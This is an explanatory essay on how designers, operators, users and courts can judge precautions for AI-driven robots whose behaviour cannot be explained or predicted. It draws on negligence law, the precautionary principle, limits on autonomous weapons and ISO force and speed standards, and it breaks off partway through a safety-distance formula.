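# Precautions for AI-based robots whose behaviour humans cannot explain

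## Unexplainable robots and what counts as a precaution

An AI-based robot moves according to a model trained on data, whereas an older industrial robot follows instructions that a programmer wrote. Some cars and warehouse machines already use such models, and several companies want to put humanoid robots into private homes. The makers and users of an AI-based robot can't always explain why it made a particular movement or predict its next one. They still have to decide how careful to be with it, and after an accident a court may have to decide whether they were careful enough.

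A lawsuit against Figure AI, a Californian company that builds humanoids for factories and homes, includes a case of this kind. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, filed the suit in a California federal court on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that one of the robots malfunctioned and punched a stainless-steel refrigerator, leaving a gash a quarter of an inch deep and narrowly missing an employee. He also alleges that a robot came within two feet of kicking a person in the head, according to the blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*. Figure calls the allegations falsehoods and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. No trial had tested the claims as of early December 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

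The complaint, as reported, gives no cause for the punch. It may have been a bad cable, which an engineer could trace. But Figure's robots run on a learned policy, a model trained on data to turn sensor readings into movements. Figure's policy, Helix, is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot motion. If such a model produced the punch, the engineers might be unable to explain it even with complete logs.

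In *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* (2020), the legal scholar Omri Rachum-Twaig asks two questions about precautions for robots whose behaviour humans cannot explain. The first is whether designers, operators or end-users can take any preventive measures. The second is how anyone can judge the measures they do take without falling back on a yes-or-no choice about the whole activity. A precaution here means any measure, short of giving up the activity, that is taken before harm occurs and makes it less likely or less severe.

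### Why the maker may not know

Suppose a robot arm runs on written rules, including one that stops it if anything comes within half a metre. If the arm hits someone, an engineer can check whether that rule fired, and may find that the distance sensor was reading 60 centimetres when the true distance was 20. Rachum-Twaig observes that one can trace any decision made by this older kind of program back to an instruction the designer gave. But somebody has to think of those instructions, and a kitchen presents more situations than a programmer can list.

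With machine learning, designers avoid this problem by setting a goal and leaving the detail to training. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs score well on examples or in trials. When the robot is working, the camera image and the instruction enter the model as numbers. The model passes them through many layers of weights, none of which is a rule about refrigerators, and outputs commands for the joints.

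The maker of an unexplainable robot has all of its weights and, with logged inputs, can often rerun the computation and reproduce the same command. But the replay does not provide a reason that a person could act on, such as that the robot mistook a reflection in a steel door for an approaching object.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which a system can be opaque, meaning that its inner workings do not show a human why it acts as it does. Some systems are opaque in practice. A competent person could understand them given unlimited time, but they have too many weights and connections to go through, and the developer may replace the model within weeks or months, before a full review is finished. Others are opaque in principle, either because no human can identify what their layers have to do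 with the task, or because the system rewrites its own program as it runs and nobody can be certain afterwards which code was running. Wood and Rebera hold that virtually every model trained on large datasets is opaque in both ways. Their claim that these models are opaque in principle is more open to dispute, since people may later learn to identify what no human can identify today.

Some robots are also more opaque than others. Wood and Rebera exclude small models from their argument because people can sometimes interpret them. Rachum-Twaig expects behaviour to be easier to explain and predict when the goal is precise and the surroundings are simple, and harder when a robot has a loosely defined job among people or keeps learning after it is sold. By that measure, an arm that sorts parcels inside a cage should be easier to explain and predict than a humanoid that tidies a family's living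 room.

Opacity also matters more in a robot than in a program that gives advice, because a person can check advice before acting on it. Wood and Rebera imagine security staff using an opaque system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard looks at the video, sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. If the same system were connected to a weapon that fires by itself, the same error may kill someone. A household robot is much less dangerous, but its policy also outputs movements, which no one checks before they take effect.

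### Unexplainable and unpredictable

Rachum-Twaig defines the robots at issue by behaviour that is "either unexplainable or unforeseeable to humans". These two properties often occur together, but behaviour can have one without the other. Behaviour is unexplainable when no human can give the reasons for it, before or after the event. It is unforeseeable when nobody can forecast it in the individual case, even if they know how often it happens on average.

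A humanoid robot's kick at an amusement park in Xinjiang, in north-west China, was unpredictable but explainable. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, a report for The Asia Business Daily, describes the robot performing a martial-arts routine for a crowd. A kindergarten boy leaned in close, and the robot's foot hit him in the abdomen during a spinning kick. He was reportedly not seriously hurt. No one could have predicted that the boy would lean in at that moment, but the kick is easy to explain because people had programmed the moves and robots of this model, the Unitree G1, are poor at noticing and avoiding sudden changes around them. Prada (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* that engineers described the robot as functioning "as intended".

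A robot's behaviour can also be predictable even when nobody can explain it. A cleaning robot might swerve left whenever it meets a certain striped rug. Within a week, the household can predict the swerve every time, but the manufacturer's engineers examine the model and cannot explain why the stripes trigger it. The household can still prevent the swerve by moving the rug.

Knowing a robot's average failure rate is different from predicting whether it will fail on a particular attempt. Figure reported in September 2026 that Helix 2.5 completed 237 of 420 household trials in 30 homes where it had not trained. Someone planning a similar trial could expect a little under half of the attempts to fail, but could not say which ones. An average like this is more useful to an insurer than to the person standing next to the robot. The failures were unfinished chores, not injuries, and the result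 does not show how often a failure would hurt someone.

Precaution may still have been possible even if the refrigerator punch was, as supposed above, both unexplainable and unpredictable. Gruendel's complaint reports impact tests in which the robot produced forces more than twenty times the human pain threshold and more than enough to fracture an adult's skull. If those tests took place as alleged, the company had reason to expect that a stray movement could badly injure a bystander, whatever caused it.

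Harm can be legally foreseeable even when no one can explain the action that caused it. Foreseeability requires that a reasonable person could have anticipated the harm, and courts generally accept that anticipating the type of harm is enough. Rachum-Twaig gives the example of a self-driving car that crosses at a red light for a reason no one can explain. The injuries and wrecked cars that follow are what anyone would expect from running a red light.

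Rachum-Twaig doubts that this will hold for more advanced robots, which might cause almost any type of harm. One of the article's examples is a home-security robot that mistakes a family member for a burglar and locks that person in the house. Someone who had prepared only for blows and falls would not have anticipated this. Rachum-Twaig adds that if the law responds by treating every type of harm as foreseeable, foreseeability no longer separates the people who could have anticipated a harm from those who could not.

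The worry is strongest for robots with access to locks, accounts or private information. A robot that can do damage only with its body can cause fewer kinds of harm. It can hit, crush, trip, burn or block someone, or drop something on them. A designer can list these harms without knowing anything about the model's weights. The list will probably have gaps, and a robot that handles medicines or looks after a child needs a longer one.

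### Who can act, and when

Rachum-Twaig names three groups who might take precautions, and each has its chance at a different moment.

Before a robot is sold, its designers choose the motors, sensors, training data and any limits on the model. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety and found that researchers concentrated on physical measures, including sensing that avoids collisions, mechanisms that yield on contact, and control methods that cope with broken parts and falls. Designers can also look for gaps in what the model has learned. The European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) mentions fruit-picking robots whose algorithms classified fruit with over 90% success, and warns that a shortcoming in the training data might still lead one to injure a person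 or an animal. European product-safety law at the time required manufacturers to assess risks before sale and to supply instructions and warnings.

Operators, the businesses that run robots to provide a service, act during use. Rachum-Twaig's imagined spa with robotic masseuses is an example. An operator decides where the robot works, who may stand near it, and what training the staff get. One company can be both designer and operator, as Figure was in its own workshop, and Gruendel's complaint covers both roles. It alleges that Figure, as designer, dropped the certification of an emergency stop and removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked. It also alleges that, while Figure was operating the robots, employees stood close to them without the required barriers or training. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's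 summary of the case, adds that the company allegedly had no formal system for reporting incidents and near misses. Whether or not a court accepts these claims, a company could have taken all of these precautions without knowing why the robot threw the punch.

End-users deal with the robot directly. A parent who leaves a robot to watch the children chose the task and the room, and may be the only adult who could have stepped in. Users also shape what a learning robot does, because it responds and may adapt to them, so Rachum-Twaig thinks they might sometimes be liable to third parties. Of the three groups, users have the least technical knowledge but are best placed to see what is happening around the robot. Designers know the most about how to build the machine, but Rachum-Twaig argues that they may know no more than anyone else about its unforeseeable behaviour.

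### The law's test of enough care

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. A claimant has to show a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm caused by the breach. Rachum-Twaig expects courts to find a duty fairly readily in robot cases, but sees more difficulty with breach.

The usual test for breach is the Hand formula, which goes back to a United States appeals court decision of 1947, *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* A precaution is owed when

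B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution (its cost in money, time and lost usefulness), P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss if the harm occurs. Leaving out a cheap measure against a likely and serious injury is negligent, and leaving out a ruinously expensive one against a remote scratch is not. With an unexplainable robot, P is the obvious gap, and there may be no good figure for L either if the type of harm is new. How to use the formula with such gaps in it is a problem of its own.

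Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm its robots cause even if it was not careless. A court therefore does not have to decide whether the company's precautions were good enough. Because the company pays for the injuries, it still has a reason to find out which precautions are worth their cost.

Economists who study accident law also distinguish the care level, which is how carefully people do something, from the activity level, which is how much, where and for what purpose they do it. A driver who checks the mirrors is taking care, and one who drives 5,000 miles a year instead of 20,000 has lowered the activity level. Courts deciding negligence cases look mainly at care, so they ask whether the driver was speeding but seldom whether the trip was worth making.

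### Precautions by degree

People can adjust a robot in several ways without giving up its use, although the second half of Rachum-Twaig's question is based on the assumption that, with nothing finer to measure, a judgement about precautions may become a judgement about using the robot at all. They can lower its speed, and an arm moving half as fast has a quarter of the kinetic energy. They can also move the robot from a family kitchen to a fenced bay, have it fold towels instead of carrying boiling water, or run it when the building is empty instead of full. With only three settings each for speed, place, task and hours, there are 81 ways to run the same robot, in addition to the option of switching it off.

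Lawyers already think this way about other machines. Rachum-Twaig quotes a commentary from an influential American restatement of product-liability law. The commentary's example of a product that is too safe for society's good is a car with a top speed of twenty miles an hour. It rejects that limit because the car would lose too much of its usefulness, but it does not conclude that the only alternatives are cars with no limits or no cars at all.

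A robot's speed is part of the level of care, while the place, tasks and hours of its use are part of the level of activity. Negligence courts seldom examine activity levels, so some of the most useful adjustments may get little attention in a lawsuit. Whether a measure counts as a precaution or as abstention also depends partly on how broadly one describes the activity. Forbidding a robot to carry boiling water gives up that activity altogether, but leaves the larger activity of having a robot in the house mostly intact.

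Another remaining task is to determine which of the 81 arrangements are safer than others, and by how much. Some comparisons need no insight into the model. For example, a slower arm of the same weight does less damage in a collision at the same spot on the body. Others are less obvious, such as whether a delivery robot is safer crossing the road at half speed, since it then spends twice as long in the traffic.

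There are four main views on what counts as a precaution when humans cannot explain a robot's behaviour. The first is that when nobody can foresee what a robot will do, the only real choice left is whether to use it. The second is that people can limit a robot's force, speed and surroundings without understanding it. The third is that opacity is a design choice, so one precaution a maker can take is to build a more intelligible robot. The fourth, which includes Rachum-Twaig's proposal, is that the law should set fixed duties, such as monitoring the robot and fitting an emergency brake, and base liability on those duties rather than on what anyone could have foreseen.

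## The case that the only real choice is whether to use the robot

People usually take a precaution against a particular danger. A warehouse puts a rail along its loading dock because workers sometimes fall off, and its managers can estimate from accident records how many falls the rail should prevent. Nobody can reason this way about a robot whose behaviour they can't predict. On the sceptical view, the only choice left is whether to use the robot.

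Rachum-Twaig asks if the only real choice is whether to use the robot, because an unexplainable robot leaves gaps in the Hand formula. Without P, the probability of harm, and L, the size of the loss, a maker can't tell whether a measure is worth its burden, or even which measures to consider. A court has the same trouble after an accident, and it must also decide what the maker should have known beforehand. It can confidently establish only that somebody chose to build or use such a robot, so it ends up ruling on the activity instead of the care taken.

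Suppose padding a home robot's arms costs $400 and would prevent a head injury that costs $200,000. The formula requires the padding if the chance of that injury over the robot's working life is above 1 in 500. If the engineers can't say whether the chance is nearer 1 in 50 or 1 in 50,000, the padding could be worth $4,000 or $4. A court that picked a number in between would be guessing. Rachum-Twaig expects that when courts cannot set the right level of care, people will have less reason to take precautions and lawsuits about care will cost more to decide.

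One reply is that P is an average, which a maker with ten thousand robots in use could estimate by counting injuries. Rachum-Twaig has a partial answer. Robots that go on learning after sale will differ according to the data and people each one encounters, so a fault found in one robot may reveal little about the next. This is a real problem for robots that learn separately in each home, but much less of one for a fleet running identical copies of a single learned policy. Even in such a fleet, updating the policy makes some of the old injury figures out of date.

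Rachum-Twaig also relies on a rough average elsewhere in the article. American law applies strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. One of the six factors that courts weigh is whether reasonable care can remove the risk, and Rachum-Twaig thinks that with AI-based robots it often cannot. Rachum-Twaig still doubts that the robots fit the category overall, partly because they may well cause less harm than similar products that humans operate. Making that comparison requires some idea of P × L, however imprecise.

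Another of the six factors is whether the activity suits its location. Rachum-Twaig suggests this factor might cover AI-based medical equipment that treats patients without human supervision. So even the part of the law that deals with whole activities can apply to just one use of a technology in a particular setting.

### Unforeseeable by design

Rachum-Twaig argues that better engineering would not solve the problem, because unpredictability is part of what the customer is buying. If designers could predict every choice a robot would face and settle each one in advance, they would not need AI. They can add some ground rules, such as a rule against killing, but if they added enough to make every act foreseeable, they would be back to writing instructions by hand.

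*Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (Karnow, 1996) made much the same argument about software a quarter of a century earlier. Karnow, a lawyer, imagined a program that notices a user's phone calls to one area code, finds a trip there in the user's calendar, and books the flight and hotel without being asked. A program trusted to make such judgements will sometimes make bad ones, but making it predictable, he wrote, would "eviscerate" it and leave it useless. He still expected the damage to have legal consequences. He thought people would refuse to treat damage done by a human artefact like damage done by a tornado, and pointed out that claimants had sued forecasters even over storms.

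Both writers are persuasive about the robot's behaviour as a whole, since nobody would buy a tidying robot that needed a list of every object in the house. But a precaution seldom requires anyone to foresee everything. With a speed limit on its arm, the robot can still be useful and pick up the toys in an order no one expected. The design argument shows that some unpredictability has to remain, but not whether it has to include the movements that hurt people.

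Learning makes a robot's behaviour harder to forecast. The Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, a post on autonomous weapons from an American non-profit, observes that foreseeing what a particular learning system will do may require knowing what it has learned, as well as how systems of its type work. Karnow (2013), in *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence*, concludes that neither negligence nor strict liability is likely to apply to the companies that sell or use truly autonomous robots, because both depend on foreseeability. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2019), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, summarise his argument that a complicated robot and its equally complicated surroundings affect each other in ways that magnify small differences, so nobody can foresee the robot's actions or the harm they do in the sense the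 law requires.

Karnow's conclusion covers only robots that are autonomous by his definition. He said that the drones of the time were not, so he was writing about future robots. The law also varies. According to the Future of Life Institute post, many American states no longer use foreseeability to decide whether conduct legally caused an injury, and instead consider whether the defendant created or increased the risk. A company that puts a strong, fast machine in a crowded room has probably increased the risk of injury, whatever its engineers know about the policy.

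### Errors that the user cannot see

The most careful argument for judging only the decision to use AI concerns people who take advice from AI systems. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) describes a doctor whose diagnostic program reports a rare disease that the doctor had missed. The program is valuable because it finds patterns that doctors can't see, but for the same reason the doctor can't check its diagnosis. The doctor has to accept or reject it more or less on faith, and being more careful doesn't make a mistake less likely.

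Selbst infers that whether the doctor acted reasonably must depend on the earlier decision to use the program. If that decision was reasonable, a court cannot blame the doctor for missing an error that no human could have detected, so the injured patient gets no compensation for negligence. If the court instead made the doctor pay for every such error, it would in effect be imposing strict liability.

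This is very close to the sceptic's conclusion, but Selbst limits it to systems designed to exceed human abilities. A self-driving car's vision system is designed to copy a human ability. People know what a dog or a bus looks like, so they can tell when the system has misidentified one, and anyone who sees the car hit something knows that it was an error. Most household robots are similar. Anyone can see that a robot has put a pan on the cat, though they may not see it in time to prevent it. Selbst's argument would apply more directly to a surgical robot that chose where to cut by a pattern that no surgeon recognised.

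Even with such systems, users may get better at judging when to trust them. Selbst cites research by Mark Sendak and colleagues on a program that detects sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, at Duke University's hospitals. Over time, the staff developed new expertise and intuitions about the tool. Courts could eventually build this kind of experience into their idea of reasonable care. Selbst still expects some errors to remain unpredictable, and notes that negligence law has always allowed for accidents that are nobody's fault.

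### How much a person has to foresee

Rachum-Twaig accepts that when a self-driving car runs a red light for a reason no one can explain, the harm it causes is of a foreseeable type. How many other cases this covers depends on how broadly a court describes the type of harm.

*Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman, 2020) compares two British cases about burns. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a worker left an open manhole unattended with warning lamps beside it. Children dropped a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned them. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but the House of Lords held that burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps near an open manhole. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cement cover fell into a cauldron of molten liquid, and an explosion below the surface burned a worker. The court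 accepted that the employer should have guarded against splashes, but it treated a burn from an explosion as different from a burn from a splash, so the worker lost.

A robot's victim would want the harm described broadly. Almost anyone who has seen the arm could have anticipated "a blow from a robot arm", but perhaps nobody could have anticipated "a blow from a robot arm that had been folding towels and for no known reason swung at head height". The narrow description makes every unexplainable accident unforeseeable, while the broad one ignores the cause. Huberman finds both approaches plausible and asks whether building or using a machine that changes its own behaviour might itself be the wrongful risk. A court that said yes would have reached the sceptic's position and would be judging only the choice to use the robot.

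Selbst gives a reason to prefer the broad description, at least for machines with one job. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that one expert took for a mistake. The move was unpredictable, but it was still a move in Go and not an action outside the game, such as flipping the board. Selbst makes the same point against a story by another legal scholar, Ryan Calo. In the story, a hybrid car learns that it runs more efficiently if it starts the day with a full battery, so it runs its engine in the garage overnight and the fumes kill the family. Selbst replies that cars are programmed only to drive, and that such behaviour is not yet a realistic risk of automating them.

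Selbst's reply is weaker for a humanoid that accepts any spoken instruction, and Selbst acknowledges that the type of harm could become hard to foresee as AI takes on more functions. Excusing developers may also be unfair. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that excusing them because the path to the harm was novel or obscure misplaces responsibility. This criticism is stronger if the developer chose an opaque design.

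### Could anyone ever know enough?

So far the sceptic has relied on what people don't know about robots today. The computer scientist Yampolskiy argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that some of this ignorance is permanent. He calls a decision unexplainable when no explanation of it can be both completely accurate and comprehensible.

His example is a program that approves or refuses mortgages based on a hundred facts about each applicant. An accurate account of a refusal would list all hundred facts and every weight in the network, but that is just a copy of the model, and the applicant would learn nothing from it. An account the applicant could understand might mention only the two most important facts, but it would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and the decision might have gone the other way without them.

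Yampolskiy argues that this is more than a practical nuisance by comparing explanation to compressing a file without losing information. An explanation has to be shorter than the model and keep everything relevant to the decision. But some files can't be shortened at all. There are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits and only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can give every string of length N its own shorter code. Yampolskiy infers that some decisions have no explanation shorter than the model.

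Yampolskiy adds that people might not understand even an accurate explanation, because it could be too long or require more intelligence than any human has. He also compares decisions to mathematical conjectures and explanations to proofs. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions must likewise have no explanation.

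These arguments show less about robots than their titles suggest. Yampolskiy is mainly concerned with superintelligent AI acting in new and unrestricted settings, and accepts that simple AI systems in narrow domains can be fully explained. The counting argument proves that some strings are incompressible, but doesn't establish whether a particular robot's decision is one of them. Training is a search for regularities, so there is no reason to treat its results as random strings. The analogy with Gödel has a similar gap, and Yampolskiy himself says his mapping need not preserve what the decisions are about.

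His standard is also far stricter than a precaution needs. An explanation that leaves out 98 of the 100 facts is inaccurate by his definition, but it may be good enough to act on. For example, if engineers find that a robot usually drops glasses when sunlight falls on the worktop, the household can close the blind, even though that explanation leaves out millions of weights that also played a part.

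Rice's theorem is more precise, and applies to prediction instead of explanation. Henry Gordon Rice, an American mathematician, published it in 1953. He proved that no procedure can examine an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether its behaviour has a given property, such as ever ordering a robot's arm to strike. This holds for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

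The proof starts by supposing that a checker could read any robot program and determine correctly whether it would ever order a strike. For any other program, M, we could write a robot program that holds the arm still, runs M in the background, and orders a strike only if M finishes. The checker's answer about the robot program would then also tell us whether M finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

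The theorem rules out a single method that works for every possible program. People sometimes take it to mean that nobody can prove anything about what an AI system will do, but it does not prevent a proof about one program or a restricted class of programs. For example, if a robot's program contains no strike command, anyone can verify by reading the program that it never orders a strike.

Many learned policies are neural networks with a fixed number of layers. Such a network does a fixed number of multiplications and additions, so each calculation is certain to finish. A digital camera can produce only a finite number of different images, so in principle somebody could feed the network every possible image and check every command that comes out. In practice, even an image of ten pixels by ten, with each pixel either black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10³⁰, and no computer could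 go through them all. The obstacle is the amount of computation, which Rice's theorem does not address.

Researchers have proved some facts about how small networks behave without having to explain what the individual neurons do. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues examined networks designed to stop unmanned aircraft from colliding, each with 300 artificial neurons and five numbers as input. They proved, for example, that across a defined range of situations with another aircraft straight ahead and approaching, the networks they checked would not advise that the way was clear.

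A sceptic can fairly answer that a VLA has billions of weights and takes in whole images, and that the computation needed for a proof can grow explosively with the size of the network. It is also hard to specify what to prove. "Another aircraft dead ahead" is easy to write as a range of distances and angles, but nobody knows how to write "a child is in the way" as a condition on pixels. Proofs about a VLA's behaviour around people are therefore a long way off, but the obstacles are the computation required and the difficulty of defining what to prove.

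A regulator could also get round the theorem by approving only the programs for which the maker supplies a proof of safety. This policy would reject some safe robots, but it is logically possible because it doesn't require a checker that gives the right answer for every program. It also means refusing particular designs instead of robots in general.

### When in doubt, refuse

Someone who accepts the sceptical argument may conclude that nobody should use unexplainable robots until their makers have shown they are safe. This is a form of the precautionary principle, an idea about acting under uncertainty that became prominent through environmental law.

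The principle comes in weaker and stronger versions. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a weak one, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Applied to robots, it would let a regulator impose a speed limit before anyone had proved that fast robots injure people, but it would not require a ban. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, is a common example of a strong version. It calls for precautionary measures when an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on those who want to carry it on. If robot makers had to prove their robots safe before selling them, and the sceptic is right that nobody can estimate the risk, the strong version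 would amount to a ban.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong version of the principle gives no guidance because it forbids every option. Acting, regulating and doing nothing all carry risks. For example, a robot that lifts frail people out of bed might drop someone. Without it, nurses injure their backs, and patients try to get up alone and fall. A rule against any course that might cause serious harm would therefore forbid both using the robot and doing without it.

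Self-driving cars raise the same problem on a larger scale. Selbst cites an estimate by the American road-safety regulator that 94 percent of crashes can be tied to a human choice or error. Automated cars would not necessarily avoid those crashes, and they might cause new ones. But if they turn out to be safer than human drivers, a decision to keep them off the road would also harm people.

According to Sunstein, the strong version still seems to give an answer because people look at only some of the risks. They notice a child hurt by a new machine more readily than an ordinary accident that a machine would have prevented. He objects to the strong version because nobody can follow the instruction "avoid the risk" when every option carries risk. He does not object to the weak version, and he supports extra caution where the worst outcome is a catastrophe.

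Defenders of the principle reply that a precaution should be proportionate. In a 2000 communication, the European Commission said that precautionary measures should fit the level of protection sought and take account of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. On this view, a total ban is sometimes the only adequate response and sometimes excessive. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel makes the idea more exact, partly by requiring that the standard of evidence and harm used to justify a precaution not also condemn that precaution.

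Suppose the standard is a plausible way for someone to be seriously injured. A robot that carries sleeping infants upstairs easily meets it. Telling parents to carry their own infants creates no comparable new danger for most families, so restricting this use passes Steel's test. A ban on all lifting robots in care homes is less likely to pass, because without the robots nurses may injure themselves and patients may fall, which meets the same standard. The test can therefore allow some refusals and reject others, which the strong version couldn't do.

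The sceptic can still object that keeping precautions proportionate to the risk requires estimates nobody has. This objection is serious when the type of harm is unknown, but less so for a robot that could drop a person, because the injuries from falls are well understood and hospitals know how often patients fall without robots. A hospital with no good estimate of the robot's failure rate could still decide to keep it away from patients with brittle bones.

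### Refusing one use: unpredictable weapons

The clearest case for refusal concerns weapons that select and attack targets without a further human decision. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and helps develop the laws of war, recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain because of the weapons' design or use. It separately recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

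Unpredictability matters more in war than in a kitchen. The laws of war require those who plan an attack to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and to call it off if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander has to judge each attack separately, which requires some idea of what the weapon will do in that attack. A good average over many attacks is not enough. Wood and Rebera add that users who don't know which mistakes an opaque weapon could make may be unable to limit its deployment to avoid them. If the weapon is out of radio range, nobody can stop an attack that has started.

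Sunstein's objection also has less force in this case. Giving up unpredictable weapons carries some military risk, but it leaves an army with all its other weapons, including autonomous ones whose effects commanders can foresee. The Red Cross proposed limits on the kinds of target those autonomous weapons may attack, how long and over what area they may operate, and the situations in which anyone may use them. It also proposed human supervision and the ability to switch them off. So the best-known call for refusing an unpredictable machine is based on the machine's effects and uses. The first ban might even allow an opaque weapon if other limits made its effects predictable enough.

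Wood and Rebera doubt that opacity alone is a reason to refuse to use a system. They argue that soldiers with good character and well-trained judgement can use opaque systems responsibly, provided they know enough about what the systems do. They say such judgement can't be reduced to rules and lets a person notice a morally important detail that a targeting system would miss. This is a good argument for keeping a trained person in charge of where and when a weapon is activated. But that person's judgement helps little after launch if they can no longer intervene, and requiring users to know enough about a system already excludes some of the weapons that the Red Cross wants to ban.

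Governments have discussed the subject for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty whose members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further consultations in New York. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross had jointly asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. The convention's expert group in Geneva was asked only to draw up elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. Its mandate left open whether that agreement would be legally binding, and states would have to decide separately to turn the elements into a ban.

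## The case that a robot can be confined without being understood

Safety engineers work mainly on what a machine can do, and much less on why it does it. If an arm's motors can't press with more than 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10-kilogram sack, that limit holds whether the arm moves because of a bad cable or a pattern in its neural network's weights that nobody will ever identify. Engineers therefore don't need to know the cause to limit how hard the arm can crush someone.

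They may still matter for other hazards, since the same arm could gently hand a child the wrong pills. The engineer therefore claims that people can deal with hazards one at a time, by setting limits that hold whatever the learned policy does.

### Remove the hazard, guard it, then warn

Machine designers take protective measures in a fixed order. They first remove or reduce the hazard through the design, for instance by fitting a weaker motor or rounding off an edge. They then guard against the remaining danger with a fence or a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the machine when someone breaks one. They rely on warnings, training and instructions only after that. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2003) explained this order in an older edition of its general machine-safety standard, ISO 12100. Protection built into the machine is likely to keep working, but even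 a well-designed guard may fail, people may get round it, and they may not follow instructions.

Early robot accidents support this. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes the 1981 death of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant. Unhooking the fence around the robot would have cut its power, but Urada climbed over the fence and accidentally activated the arm, which crushed him. His colleagues didn't know that opening the fence would have switched the robot off. In 1984 an American worker crossed a safety rail to clear up scrap metal, and the back end of a robot crushed him. He had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier.

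Both robots ran on written instructions, so engineers could explain every movement, but this did not protect either man. A slower or weaker machine might have protected them, even though the fence was ignored.

The order matters even more when nobody can predict the robot. A useful warning has to describe what to expect, and a label on an unpredictable arm can't include much beyond "may move at any time". A designer can fit a weaker motor without predicting what the arm will do. Under ISO 12100, users as well as manufacturers are expected to take all the measures available to them, according to OSHwiki, the online encyclopedia of the European Union's workplace safety agency. OSHwiki puts the number of fatal accidents with machinery and work equipment in 2021 at around 300.

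### Limiting how hard a robot can hit

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. Its first part is for robot manufacturers, and its second is for integrators, the firms that install robots in a workplace. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the new edition with the 2011 edition and finds that the largest addition to the second part concerns robots that share space with people. ISO had covered these robots since 2016 in a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066, and has now moved that specification's contents into the standard.

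One method the standard allows is to let the robot touch people with limited force and pressure. An annex gives the limits for 29 regions of the body. It distinguishes clamping, where the robot traps a hand against a table, from a free impact, where the hand can recoil. The figures are guidance, but the binding text refers to them, and integrators now have to measure contact forces and pressures. Hartmann and colleagues add that contact with the head or face requires its own risk assessment.

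A limit on force becomes a limit on speed in two steps, which *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) sets out. The first step treats the body region as a spring of stiffness k. Compressing it until it pushes back with the maximum force F takes an energy of F²/2k, so the impact may not deliver more than that. The second step finds the speed at which the impact carries exactly this energy. If the moving part of the robot has effective mass m_r and the body region m_h, the energy of the collision is ½μv², where μ = m_r·m_h/(m_r + m_h). Setting the two energies equal gives

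v_max = F / √(μk)

Suppose the force limit is 140 newtons, the stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre, and the two masses are 10 kg for the arm and 40 kg for the person's chest. Then μ is 8 kg and the arm may move at up to 0.31 m/s. A lighter arm, with an effective mass of 2.5 kg, could move at up to 0.58 m/s and press no harder on impact. The formula does not depend on why the arm moved, so a speed limit of this kind, had it been in force, would have covered the refrigerator punch that Gruendel alleges.

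The first drawback is that limiting force is not enough. A screwdriver concentrates even a modest force on a tiny area, so whether the robot stays within the pressure limits depends on what it is holding. The second is that 0.31 m/s is slow. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, observe that integrators often hold a robot to the lowest permitted speed across its whole workspace, even where a collision is unlikely.

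### Keeping enough distance to stop

The alternative is to let the robot move fast and make sure it can stop before anyone reaches it. The standard calls this speed and separation monitoring. The distance that must always remain between robot and person is

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person moves before the robot has stopped. S_r is how far the robot moves before it begins to brake, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C is how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. The two Z terms allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

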